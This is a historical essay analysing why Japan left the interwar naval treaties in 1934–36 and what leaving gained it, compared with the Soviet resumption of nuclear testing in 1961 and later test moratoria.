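Ambassador Saito delivered the notice in Washington on 29 December 1934. The text in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German record of treaties, only invokes Article XXIII and states that the treaty will cease to be in force after 31 December 1936. In an accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". He denied that Japan intended to enlarge its navy. The Press Association's *Japan to Act* quoted him as saying Japan would discard half its fleet in return for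 a common limit.

Japan's withdrawal surprised few people abroad. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) noted that experts had long predicted it, but called Japan's talk of disarmament "disingenuous to the point of hypocrisy". In the *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, expressed regret but accepted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty. A telegram in the U.S. State Department files shows that American delegates had advised against penalising Japan for something it had a legal right to do. Japan left lawfully, with two years' warning, and suffered little diplomatic damage.

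The full conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. *Admiral Nagano's Difficulty*, a newspaper report from the time, said that the chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Nagano, had instructions to allow "no rupture but no concession". The other delegations were willing to reconsider Japan's proposal for a common upper limit, but only if Japan would drop it for good if they rejected it again. On 15 January 1936 Nagano restated the proposal, the others explained their objections, and the Japanese withdrew from the conference.

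The walkout ended any realistic hope of a replacement treaty that included Japan, but it had no legal effect on the two existing treaties, which were already due to end that December. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1936), a Japanese spokesman said his country did not want to match British and American naval building and would not start a race, though he added that American building to treaty limits "causes uneasiness". The Washington Post saw "no cause for excitement". American and British leaders were confident that they would win any race.

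### Strategy, status or faction?

Lionel Fatton, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (2017) that leaving was strategically rational for the navy as an institution. Its duty was to oppose arms control that endangered national security, and he believes the treaties did so by the mid-1930s. In his view, the government should have put diplomacy first, but it gave in to the navy because of faults in the relationship between civilians and the military that dated from the early Meiji era, in the nineteenth century.

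In a book on the subject, Fatton adds that politicians gradually adopted military officers' tendency to distrust other countries, plan for the worst case and want as much power as they can get. The navy persuaded policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile, and Japan "overbalanced in a myopic but conscious way", arming itself more than the threat required. Japan's leaders seem to have known the risk. According to the Evening Post's *Japan and Naval Race* (1935), Osumi told the upper house in January 1935 that Japan would meet a naval race even if the people had to live on rice gruel.

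Fatton's account fits the numbers well, since a competent naval staff would not have ignored a coming fall from 99 to 70 percent. But he is arguably too generous in calling the exit rational. Kato Tomosaburo considered the same problem in 1921 and concluded that an unlimited race with the United States was worse for Japan's security than a poor ratio. The faults that dated from the nineteenth century were also present in 1922 and 1930, when Japanese leaders accepted limits over the Fleet Faction's objections, so something else must have changed by 1934.

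Oh argues that Japanese leaders in the 1920s accepted a smaller navy because they valued a respected place among the great powers more than extra ships. They continued to accept it despite two serious insults. In 1919 the United States and Britain kept a statement of racial equality out of the League's covenant, and in 1924 Congress barred Japanese immigrants. But during the Depression, the public turned against the leaders who had defended both naval restraint and austerity. The rival idea, that Japan should claim equal status by having an equal right to arms, then prevailed.

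In November 1934 Matsudaira told Davis that resentment at the immigration law was the real cause of Japanese hostility to the ratio. Roosevelt called this "a smoke screen". Oh's chronology partly supports Roosevelt, because Japan signed the London treaty six years after the law passed. The resentment was real, but it did not determine policy while the moderates were in charge.

Status does explain Japan's demand for parity better than strategy can. By the navy's own rule of thumb, 70 percent was enough to defend Japan, yet by 1934 the navy was demanding parity, while Japanese diplomats insisted that Japan would not build that many ships. A government concerned with status might well want the right to an equal fleet without the expense of building one. Osumi made a similar argument in an interview with the journalist Gareth Jones (1935), saying that the three powers led separate parts of the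 world and should meet as equals.

But equal totals would also have given Japan a large military advantage. Britain and the United States had to protect other oceans, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. A senior British admiral told the Americans in April 1934 that Japan already had "defensive" parity under the existing ratios. An officer who cared only about Japan's rank and one who cared only about winning a battle near Japan would both have asked for a common upper limit, so we cannot infer from the demand which motive mattered more.

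The Depression may also have affected Japan's decision more directly than Oh suggests. In the 1920s, governments thought that cutting arms spending would promote prosperity, and naval treaties helped them cut it. By the mid-1930s, as the U.S. Naval Institute points out, deficit spending, including on warships, was reviving economies, and Japan's revived quickly. This removed a finance minister's strongest reason for keeping the treaties, whatever he thought about status.

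Other historians focus on the navy's internal struggle and its campaign for public support. *Return to great power competition* (2022), a study of naval publicity, finds that friendly journalists argued each faction's case in the 1920s. The navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the invasion of Manchuria, and tried to regain it from mid-1933. Its public relations office then published many booklets and pamphlets.

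The date suggests that the navy may have had a budget motive. That summer the naval staff also promised to fight "tooth and nail" for its budget, and tension with the Soviet Union on the Manchurian border was helping the army claim money that the navy wanted. A crisis due in 1935 was useful to the navy in that dispute. But the same study finds the pamphlets remarkably complete and a faithful reflection of officers' thinking, so the navy probably believed in the danger it was publicizing.

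Publicity helped make the exit popular, and the purge removed the people who might have stopped it, but neither explains why the Fleet Faction disliked the limits in the first place. The faction had opposed them since 1921, even though the Washington treaty stopped the biggest naval building programme the US Congress had ever approved.

The change in the navy's leadership probably mattered most. In 1928 most of the navy was content with the Washington system, but by 1932 Japan was proposing ratios far above it. American building cannot explain that shift, because the United States was still well short of its treaty limits. The London treaty explains some of it, because it threatened to reduce Japan's share of heavy cruisers later in the decade. The Depression, the invasion of Manchuria and the murders more easily explain the rest, since they discredited or frightened the people who had previously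 resisted such demands.

### Opportunity or vulnerability?

Japan's navy faced a period of vulnerability, and it used the prospect of giant battleships to argue, at least internally, that leaving the treaties would end it. The fall in the ratio was real. Hall's tonnage figures support it, the Vinson–Trammell Act set a timetable for it, and Japanese leaders discussed it before they acted.

Their statements are weaker evidence than private minutes would be, because Osumi was speaking to governors and legislators whose support he wanted. His call to "grasp the opportunity" referred to the chance the conference gave Japan to escape the limits, which he justified by pointing to the arming of other powers. He did not claim that Japan had a temporary advantage it could exploit.

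Japan had a temporary advantage in 1934, when its fleet was close to American strength in several classes. But it could not use this advantage by leaving the treaties, because the notice period ran to the end of 1936 and the ships from the American 1933 program would be arriving by then. Japan would have had to go to war or negotiate a better ratio while the Americans were still behind. It tried to negotiate in London, but the Americans refused to discuss changing the ratio.

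The big battleships come closer to a window of opportunity, because Japan could get the advantage it expected from them only by leaving the treaties, and a determined rival could eventually remove that advantage. But the opportunity was not about to disappear in 1934. The canal would have been just as narrow two years later, and waiting would have done Japan little harm except in relation to the American programme. Officers were in a hurry because the ratio was falling, and the plan for the Yamato helps explain why they thought they could manage without a treaty.

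The exact date of Japan's notice is weak evidence of its motive, because the treaty set 31 December 1934 as the deadline for giving notice to leave at the first opportunity. A navy that cared about status or its budget would have wanted to meet that deadline as much as one that feared American ships. If Congress had rejected the Vinson–Trammell bill, the Fleet Faction would still have controlled the navy and would probably still have demanded parity, but it would have had a harder time persuading the cabinet that the matter was urgent.

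Even then, someone in the cabinet would have had to repeat Hamaguchi's 1930 warning that Japan would lose an unlimited naval race. Diplomats and even some generals did repeat it before the London conference failed, but no admiral in high office still agreed with them, and they knew that prime ministers who stood in the way had been shot.

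## What did leaving the treaties gain Japan?

From 1 January 1937 Japan could build whatever warships it liked. By late 1941 its fleet was about as strong relative to the American fleet as it had been when the treaties ended, and its naval planners expected that ratio to fall by more than half by 1944. Leaving the treaties gave Japan two aircraft carriers and the two largest battleships in the world. The carriers helped it much more than the battleships, which were of little use.

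### What Japan built

The notice period gave Japan's designers some time to prepare. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020), they had settled by late 1935 on nine 18-inch guns and a speed of at least 27 knots. But they then gave up on diesel engines, which were causing trouble in other Japanese ships, and the navy approved the final design only in March 1937. It still had to improve its dockyards to take a ship of that size before it could start work.

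The navy laid down the Yamato on 4 November 1937, 308 days after the treaties expired, and its sister ship, the Musashi, on 29 March 1938. Navypedia's *Yamato battleships* gives the Yamato's completion date as 16 December 1941, nine days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the Musashi's as 5 August 1942. Each ship displaced 63,200 tons, 80 percent more than the old treaty limit of 35,000.

Sources disagree about how much each Yamato-class battleship cost. Nippon Rikukaigun's *IJN weapons' prices*, a list on a private research site, gives 147.7 million yen, or about $41 million at the pre-war exchange rate. Wikiwand's *Yamato-class battleship* gives 250 million yen, or about $69 million. *Imperial Japanese Navy (IJN)*, a list of the navy's building plans, puts the whole shipbuilding budget of the 1937 programme at 806.5 million yen. At the higher price, the programme's two battleships would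 have taken 62 percent of that budget, leaving little more than 300 million yen for two large carriers, 18 destroyers and many smaller vessels. At the lower price, they would have taken 37 percent, which fits the budget better, though the final cost may have exceeded what the navy had planned to spend.

Even at the lower price, the pair cost about as much as three of the new Shokaku-class carriers with their aircraft. The U.S. Naval Institute considers the money wasted. It argues that preparing for one decisive battle kept Japan's admirals from seeing that they needed better intelligence and defences against submarines. HistoryNet traces their belief in a decisive battle to Japan's victory over the Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905. The navy saved the battleships for such a battle, and neither fired on an enemy warship before October 1944. American aircraft sank the Musashi that month and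 the Yamato the following April. Japan laid down two more ships of the class in 1940, but completed one as a carrier and scrapped the other unfinished.

The two Shokaku-class carriers are a better argument for leaving. Japan had used almost all its treaty tonnage by 1934, so it could hardly have built them within the limits. It completed both in 1941, in time for the attack on Pearl Harbor. But the exit was not the only reason for the building boom. The navy also sped up construction after war with China broke out in 1937, according to a catalogue of Japanese naval histories at ibiblio.

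### Why London and Washington stayed calm

The Los Angeles Times greeted Japan's walkout from the London conference in January 1936 with "So now for a naval race!" The British and American governments were also calm, partly because they expected to win and partly because, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, each had a plan that did not depend on Japan. Britain had a base at Singapore, planned to send its main fleet there in a crisis, and had separate naval agreements with other European states. The United States was building up to its treaty limits, and its new submarines and carriers could sail twice as far as their predecessors. The ban on new American bases in the western Pacific would also end when the Washington treaty lapsed.

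Neither Roosevelt nor the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, had staked his reputation on the conference, so its failure did them little political damage at home. In May 1936 Norman H. Davis asked the Senate to ratify a new treaty without Japan and called Japan's absence "regrettable but unavoidable" (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936).

Those who expected Japan to lose a naval arms race were right about the long run, because American industry could outbuild Japan's several times over. But turning that capacity into warships takes years, and they gave less thought to how the American and Japanese fleets would compare in the meantime. Britain relied on its naval base at Singapore, which Japan captured in 1942.

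### The escalation clauses

The treaty that Davis was defending, which the United States, Britain and France had signed on 25 March 1936, kept the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship but did not limit how many a navy could build. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that the drafters had planned for a Japanese refusal. They limited guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the Washington treaty had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. If a country outside the treaty authorised or built a ship beyond the limits, any member could exceed them too, after notifying the others and allowing three months for consultation.

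Britain had pressed for the smaller gun, largely to save money, according to the Navy General Board, a naval history site. Britain gave 14-inch guns to the two battleships it ordered in 1936, although few people expected Japan to agree to the limit. In early 1937 the British ambassador in Tokyo was about to ask whether Japan wanted to be the only government opposing it, according to *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, a U.S. State Department document. Japan did not accept the limit, which then rose to 16 inches, too late for the two British ships. Britain's restraint therefore left those ships with weaker guns and did Japan no harm.

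Raising the tonnage limit took longer because the other powers first had to establish what Japan was building. Hansard (1938) records that by early February 1938 members of the British Parliament were asking about Japanese battleships of 43,000 tons, and Time reported a figure of 46,000. On 5 February, three months after construction of the Yamato began, the British, American and French ambassadors delivered notes in Tokyo. In its note, printed in the newspaper article *Text of Notes* (Papers Past), Britain complained that Japan had given no assurance that it would keep to the limits, and asked for a reply by 20 February.

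Japan refused on 12 February. It replied, according to a report at Papers Past, that there was "no logical reasoning" in assuming that a government which kept quiet must be building oversized ships. At the start of April the United States invoked the escalation clause. Japanese naval circles then warned, according to *Navy Strength* at Papers Past, that if other countries built larger ships Japan would have to do the same. The navy had laid down the Musashi, its second oversized ship, three days before. The same circles were more candid about why Japan would not disclose its plans, saying that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy.

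The three powers agreed a new limit on 30 June 1938, and it took effect the same day, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Hansard gives the limit as 45,000 tons and adds that Britain meant to stop at 40,000. The powers reached agreement less than five months after the first notes. But they were responding to rumours about Japan's ship, and the new limit was still 18,000 tons below its actual size.

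### The American building programme

After Japan's refusal in February, a New York Times correspondent wrote that only Congress could now prevent the United States from building the greatest navy in history. The report, reprinted in Papers Past's *Sky as Limit*, said that officials took the refusal as a challenge to a "blue sky" building race. Congress passed a naval expansion act in 1938. In the summer of 1940 it approved a doubling of the fleet's tonnage, and by February 1941 it had authorised 368 new fighting ships and 338 others, according to Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*.

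Zimm attributes this expansion to the rise of Nazi Germany and the war in Europe as well as to Japanese aggression. France surrendered in June 1940, and Congress might well have voted for a larger fleet that summer even if Japan had never left the treaties. Japan's exit still mattered because it had removed the legal limit on the American fleet's total size.

On 1 December 1941, according to Zimm, the United States had 82 major surface warships under construction and Japan had 21. The American total included eight battleships and five carriers. Japan's included four battleships, all of the Yamato class, and three carriers.

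The first new American battleships were in service before Pearl Harbor. The London treaty had left the United States with fifteen battleships, and Zimm counts seventeen in commission before the attack. Three more had joined the fleet by April 1942, although the crews of some of these ships were still training.

### The balance in 1941 and the forecasts

Zimm puts the overall ratio of American to Japanese tonnage in 1936 at close to 10:7. The best Japanese figures for late 1941 are in ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a history that former Japanese officers compiled after the war. The Japanese navy estimated the ratio at about 10:7, or 10:7.5 excluding ships on both sides that were unfit for battle. Five years without limits had therefore improved Japan's ratio from about 10:7 to 10:7.5 at most.

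The planners expected this to change quickly. The United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, while Japan had less than 320,000. Japan planned to add 130,000 tons a year, and the planners thought it could add no more than 300,000 even if it devoted its whole economy to shipbuilding. On the most optimistic view, Japan would have half of American strength in 1943 and 30 percent or less in 1944. The history gives no ratio for 1942, but linear interpolation between the surrounding figures puts it at about 60 percent, the ratio that had caused so much resentment in 1922.

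American officers had a rule of thumb that shows what these ratios meant in a battle near Japan. As Zimm explains, they assumed that a fleet lost a tenth of its effectiveness for every thousand nautical miles it sailed from its main base. A fleet of strength 10 would therefore fight at strength 7 in the western Pacific. Applying that rule to the Japanese figures gives the following:

| Date | Japan's strength, if the US has 10 | US strength in the western Pacific | US advantage there |
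|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 7 | 7 | None |
| End of 1941 | 7 to 7.5 | 7 | None, or slightly behind |
| 1943 (forecast) | 5 | 7 | 40 percent |
| 1944 (forecast) | 3 or less | 7 | At least 133 percent |

The rule is crude, and it ignores the fact that some American ships were in the Atlantic, which improved Japan's odds in 1941. The forecasts also come from a post-war history, so hindsight may have influenced them. But the trend was clearly against Japan, and the outlook was worse in the air, where the planners expected Japan's navy to get 4,000 aircraft in 1942 and the American services to get 47,900.

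### A second window

In 1934 Japan's navy feared a gradual decline as the United States filled its treaty allowance over eight years. By late 1941 the Japanese navy expected to lose about a third of its relative strength within two years. It also had a temporary advantage that it could use if it fought soon and close to home. Japan therefore faced a window of opportunity as well as one of vulnerability, and had much less time to act than in 1934.

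Japan's leaders said so privately before they went to war. On 5 November the army's chief of staff, Sugiyama, told a conference in the emperor's presence that each day of delay would "place us at a greater disadvantage". According to the account at ibiblio, his first reason was that Japan could not keep up with the United States in an arms race, especially in aircraft. He also mentioned the growing American defences in the Philippines, closer cooperation among Japan's enemies, and the danger of having to fight in the north as well once spring came.

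The navy's leaders were more hesitant. Shimada, the navy minister, thought the fleet had a very good chance in the opening battles "with the present power ratio" but had little confidence in a war that reached its third year. Nagano, who had led the walkout from London in 1936, was now chief of the naval staff. He expected to do well at first if the war began in early December, but said it was hard to tell whether Japan could win several years later. Both men argued that if war was coming, Japan should fight before the balance got worse.

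It is unclear how much of this goes back to leaving the treaties. The historian Stephen Pelz, whose 1974 book the U.S. Naval Institute cites, saw the failure of the London conference as the start of a naval race that culminated at Pearl Harbor. Zimm writes that the Japanese could see their favourable ratio would not last. A historian writing for NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, instead places the immediate origins of the war with the United States in Japan's occupation of southern Indochina in July 1941. That occupation grew out of the war in China and led the United States to cut off Japan's oil.

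These accounts are compatible, because Pelz was explaining a long rivalry and the NIDS historian was explaining a decision made over a few months. The oil embargo probably did more than the naval ratio to cause the war in 1941. Without fuel, even a fleet equal to the American one would have been useless. In 1934, Japan's navy had also foreseen a serious decline in its ratio and had not proposed war, but it could respond then by leaving the treaties. By 1941 it had no such remedy, and the falling ratio made it harder to argue for waiting. The naval race therefore helps more to explain why Japan attacked in December than why it chose war.

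### How long was Japan's lead?

The natural date for Japan's first military result is the completion of the Yamato on 16 December 1941, since the ship was the main thing Japan could not have built under the treaties. It is harder to decide what counts as a comparable American result. If any new battleship counts, the United States was first, because it had two in service before 7 December 1941.

| Counting from | Days to the Yamato | Days to two new American battleships | Japan's lead |
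|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, 29 December 1934 | 2,544 | Fewer than 2,535 | None (at least 9 days behind) |
| Expiry, 31 December 1936 | 1,811 | Fewer than 1,802 | None (at least 9 days behind) |
| Yamato laid down, 4 November 1937 | 1,503 | Fewer than 1,494 | None (at least 9 days behind) |

The starting date changes how much warning the Americans had, but not the lead. They had almost seven years from the notice and four from the laying of the keel. They did not ask about the ship until they sent notes in February 1938, three months after the keel was laid, but even if they had done nothing before then, they would have had nearly four years. They had actually begun rebuilding their fleet in 1933.

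The United States never completed a battleship as large and as heavily armed as the Yamato, so by that measure Japan never lost its lead, but the United States did not need such a ship. Zimm calculates that in the second half of 1942, despite its losses at Pearl Harbor, it could have sent fifteen battleships to sea against Japan's eleven. Five of the fifteen were modern ships with 16-inch guns, while the Yamato was the only new Japanese ship in his count. The Japanese were largely right that the Panama Canal would limit the size of American battleships, but it did not limit how many the United States could have.

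Japan kept the Yamato's design well hidden. In 1942 American intelligence thought the ship displaced 45,000 tons and carried 16-inch guns, and according to NavWeaps, an intercepted message helped to sustain the mistake about the guns in October 1943. The Japanese had called the 18-inch gun a "special type 40 cm" from the start to mislead eavesdroppers. But because nobody abroad knew the ship's power, it could not deter the United States or win Japan a better ratio in negotiations. The rumours still alarmed Japan's rivals enough to make them raise their own limits.

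### If Japan had stayed

If the three powers had renewed the old limits and both navies had built everything they were allowed, Japan would have had 65 percent of the American total in capital ships, cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined. Including carriers, at 60 percent, would lower this slightly. Japan actually had 70 to 75 percent at the end of 1941 and expected 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent or less in 1944. On these figures, leaving the treaties gained Japan at most ten percentage points in 1941 and left it about fifteen points worse off in 1943 and thirty-five in 1944.

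Japan would also have kept the ban on new American bases in the western Pacific. The ban would have left an advancing American fleet without a major dockyard in the Philippines, though it would not have stopped the troops and aircraft that worried Sugiyama from arriving there.

Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, gives a reason to doubt that the treaties favoured Japan. He argues that without the Washington treaty Japan would probably have built well beyond 60 percent of American strength in battleships, because Congress was unwilling to fund the fleet that American admirals wanted. If Congress had remained unwilling, Japan could have gained a great deal by leaving in 1936. But Congress voted in 1934 for a fleet at full treaty strength, so this gain was already unlikely when Japan gave notice. Japan had also been secretly exceeding the limits while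 still in the treaties. Zimm writes that it declared two carriers at 10,500 tons each when they exceeded 18,000. It might have kept understating tonnage if it had stayed.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, many Japanese who lived through the war came to believe that the limits had served their country well. They thought Japan had prospered and grown in relative strength under the limits, and might even have avoided the war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals. Catastrophic defeat gave them good reason to think well of the policy their leaders had abandoned, but the tonnage figures support their view.

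But the treaties might not have protected Japan for long. Under the Washington treaty's wartime clause, if a party at war suspended its limits and the parties could not agree on new terms, the others could suspend theirs too. Britain went to war in September 1939. Even if Japan had stayed, the United States could have used that clause to begin its large naval expansion in 1940, and Japan's share would then have fallen at about the same time as the navy's planners actually expected.

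## Does opportunity explain both exits, and do states usually leave when they see one?

Opportunity explains neither exit well. Khrushchev resumed testing mainly to put pressure on the West over Berlin. Japan's navy saw a window of vulnerability rather than opportunity, and it may have got its way only because officers who had opposed the limits since 1921 had already taken control of it. In several other cases, a government had reasons to test and was free to do so but held back for a year or more.

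### The verdict of the three tests

| Test | Soviet Union, 1961 | Japan, 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Did leaders express the belief beforehand? | Not a belief in a lead. Khrushchev spoke of accumulated inventions and of Berlin | Yes, a belief in coming weakness, but mostly in speeches meant to win support |
| Did the timing follow the window? | Only by days or weeks. The backlog of designs had been growing since 1958 | Partly. American building made the matter urgent, but the demand for a better ratio came first |
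| Do rival explanations fit less well? | No. Bargaining over Berlin fits better | Only in part. Faction and status better explain the demand for parity |
| Verdict | Bargaining, by a government with weapons ready to test | A window of vulnerability, which mattered because opponents of the limits ran the navy |

The conclusion about Japan is more secure, because the tonnage figures show that a real decline was coming. The conclusion about the Soviet Union relies heavily on conversations in which Khrushchev was trying to influence foreigners, and it would have to change if a record turned up of him asking his scientists how soon the Americans could respond.

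American scientists thought the Soviet Union might also be facing a window of vulnerability. In the summer of 1961, Panofsky's panel reported to Kennedy on whether the United States needed to test. According to the summary in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, the Soviet Union had a "strong incentive" to test, especially if it wanted smaller, more mobile weapons. These would make up for an "anticipated loss of security of their present missile force" when a certain system came into use. Censors removed the system's name, but it may have been American reconnaissance satellites, which could find fixed missiles more easily than mobile ones.

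If Soviet leaders shared this worry, they had a reason to test before that system was ready. But the panel was guessing at Soviet motives, and Khrushchev talked mostly about very large bombs and missile defence. The panel's view makes the verdict on the Soviet exit a little less certain, though the Berlin crisis still fits the dates better.

### Does weakness point to fear?

Weakness alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union and Japan left when they did, because both had been weaker overall than the United States for as long as the limits had existed. Weaker states have more to fear, but two cases are little evidence that fear drove the exits. If the weaker and stronger sides were equally likely to leave, the weaker side would be the one to leave in both cases a quarter of the time.

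Being weaker also had opposite implications in the two cases. The naval treaties held back American shipyards, so they protected Japan. The test moratorium held back Soviet designers, who had more catching up to do, so it protected the American lead in warheads. The Panofsky panel compared three possibilities:

| Who tests | The panel's forecast for nuclear weapons technology |
|---|---|
| Neither side | The United States keeps some superiority for some time |
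| Both sides | Both probably reach about the same level fairly soon |
| Only the Soviet Union, secretly and underground | The Soviet Union could move ahead after three to four years of extensive testing |

According to this forecast, the Soviet Union could hope to catch up by testing even if the United States tested too. But the Soviet Union could have taken that opportunity just as well in 1962 or 1963.

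Defense Secretary McNamara argued in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament* that if both sides tested, the advances would probably matter more to the United States because of the two countries' different strategic positions. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, took a similar view. McGeorge Bundy was sceptical, and warned in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8* that professional soldiers tended to think about what their own side could do with new weapons while "minimizing what the enemy can do with the same opportunity". Officials who make that mistake will see opportunities that do not exist.

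The Soviet tests that autumn seem to have shown that the panel was closer to right, since Bethe's group found that Soviet warheads had caught up in many areas. So when predicting who will want to leave a limit, it helps to ask which side the limit holds back, as well as which side is weaker. But this would not have predicted Japan's exit, because Japan's navy gave up a limit that protected it.

### Two breakouts cannot give a rate

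The Soviet and Japanese cases are useful for studying how breakouts happen. But, like the wars Van Evera studied, they can't show how often states act on a window, because they leave out the states that saw one and stayed. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that both exits did follow from windows. They would then fit either of these invented histories:

| Invented history | Windows that led to exit | Windows in which the state stayed | Share that led to exit |
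|---|---|---|---|
| States usually leave | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| States rarely leave | 2 | 48 | 4% |

The third column is hard to fill in for real cases, because a government that considers leaving and decides against it has nothing to announce, and its papers may stay secret for decades.

Large collections of agreements do not yet solve this problem. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) analyses 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 percent of them, or about 50, had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The analysis, which was part of a two-day event in April 2026, classified what each agreement provided for, not whether the parties kept to it, so it gives no rate of exit or compliance.

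When nobody checks compliance, a state can break a limit without anyone recording it, so the count of known breakouts is probably too low. The count of known opportunities to leave is probably too low as well, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

The comparison cases below are not a random sample either, and all of them concern nuclear testing. They show that states sometimes stay when they have reasons to leave, and they suggest why.

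### The United States holds back, 1960–61

From January 1960 the United States was free to test if it announced its intention first, and its military leaders wanted new tests. Twining had told the secretary of defence in 1959 that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered them vital to national security (*Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*). Late that year Christian Herter, the secretary of state, proposed waiting without making a promise. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, he wanted the government to think of the moratorium as continuing from week to week, while saying publicly that it had no present intention of testing.

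The United States waited more than twenty months. In March 1961 McCloy accepted, in *Memorandum From the President's Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*, that the country might eventually have to test, but only after exhausting all reasonable steps towards a treaty.

By July McNamara wanted to start preparing for tests. He proposed 44 over about two years, plus ten small safety tests, at a cost of about $465 million excluding the nuclear material. All tests in the first six months would be underground. The political reason he listed as most important was that testing would demonstrate American resolve as a crisis over Berlin approached. He also feared that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret.

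That month, Khrushchev and the US government both saw tests as a way to look firm over Berlin, but the United States did not test until the Soviet Union had. The Berlin crisis alone therefore can't have been enough to make a government resume testing.

Kennedy's National Security Council discussed the Panofsky report on 8 August. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Panofsky told the council that a test ban limited American weapons development, but that other technical work could make up for much of this. He said the ban would weaken the country in the long run, but the matter was not critical in the short run. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who had succeeded Twining as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Chiefs did not object to a "reasonable delay", depending on what that meant.

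The argument turned largely on whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret. McNamara assumed that it would test if the United States did, which on the panel's forecast would lead to rough parity. If the United States waited, it would keep its lead if the Soviet Union was also waiting, but could fall behind if the Soviet Union was cheating. A simple formula, which neither the panel nor McNamara used, shows what follows. Let *q* be the chance that the Soviet Union is cheating, *A* the value of keeping the lead rather than having parity, and *L* the loss from falling behind parity. Waiting is better than testing if

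(1 − *q*)*A* > *qL*, which simplifies to *q* < *A*/(*A* + *L*).

If falling behind would do twice as much harm as keeping the lead would do good, the United States should wait whenever it thinks the chance of Soviet cheating is below one in three. The panel thought the Soviet Union would need at least three years of extensive secret testing to move ahead, so a short wait is safer than a long one.

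McNamara reasonably replied that the moratorium had already lasted almost three years, so if the Soviet Union had been cheating from the start, a few more months might matter a great deal. The panel could not rule out cheating, and Panofsky told the meeting that a country could always hide its tests if it tried hard enough. McNamara conceded that the case for testing would be weaker if the United States could be sure that the Soviet Union was not testing.

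The United States had political reasons to delay resuming tests. McCloy wanted to wait until 1962 because the UN General Assembly was about to meet. Kennedy agreed that the UN was a serious problem, but thought the United States should clearly resume testing "fairly soon". *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1961) records that on 27 July he had already decided to send his negotiator, Arthur Dean, back to Geneva for "one last try". In *Memorandum from Dean to McCloy, August 18*, Dean urged that Kennedy announce nothing about testing during the Geneva talks or the UN session, but did not object to private orders to prepare.

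Even Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, accepted that politics should set the date, writing that underground tests should resume "as soon as it is politically expedient". This supports Lebow's point that leaders avoid taking personal responsibility for breaking the peace. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, believed the Russians were hoping for an American test that would free them to follow, and Khrushchev told McCloy much the same. For a time, each government had a reason to wait for the other to test first and take the blame.

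American restraint had limits, though. After the August meeting, Kennedy allowed laboratory explosions of up to one ton of TNT equivalent, two hundred times the previous limit of ten pounds. The government did not count these explosions as tests. Bundy told him that nobody saw much net advantage in resuming full tests before the end of 1961, and that the real question was whether to test early in 1962 or wait another year or two. If Khrushchev had held off into 1962, the Americans might well have resumed testing first.

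The Soviet tests soon made the Joint Chiefs less patient. They were not asking for atmospheric tests in August, but by late September Lemnitzer (1961) was requesting them on the Chiefs' behalf in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, September 29*. He also opposed any new moratorium that would prevent such tests, unless an effective inspection system was already working.

### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–87

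The next Soviet moratorium ended because the United States would not join it. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests and said the halt would last only until the end of the year unless the United States did the same. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, write that the Reagan administration refused because it wanted to keep developing new nuclear weapons. Gorbachev still kept the moratorium going until February 1987, about eighteen months.

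He also let American seismologists monitor the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan with their own instruments, starting in July 1986, which Khrushchev had refused to consider. Hardliners in the Politburo objected, but by then the Americans had already arrived. Their data provided evidence against American officials' suggestions that the Soviet Union was cheating with small explosions. The House of Representatives voted for a one-year American moratorium on tests above one kiloton if the Soviet halt continued, but the administration did not change its policy.

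Opportunity does little to explain why the Soviet Union resumed testing. It had no temporary lead to exploit, and it had let the United States test alone for eighteen months and gain results it did not have. A state seeking a military advantage would be unlikely to wait that long. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, helped arrange the monitoring and sympathized with Gorbachev's aims, but the main dates support his account.

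Reagan's officials also suggested that the Soviet Union had no immediate need for more tests because it had just finished a series. Eisenhower had made a similar complaint about the Soviet halt in 1958. If they were right, stopping hindered Soviet weapons development little at first, but more as new designs accumulated. A government may therefore leave a moratorium even if nothing outside the country has changed.

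### A deadline in 1996

An approaching ban can itself create a window, because a state that still wants test data has to collect it before the ban begins. France tested in 1995 and 1996, after a pause of about three years and shortly before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996. The timing fits a closing window, though it does not prove what French leaders believed. France may have left its pause so that it could later accept a permanent ban. If so, it wanted information it could use under the ban rather than a lead over a rival.

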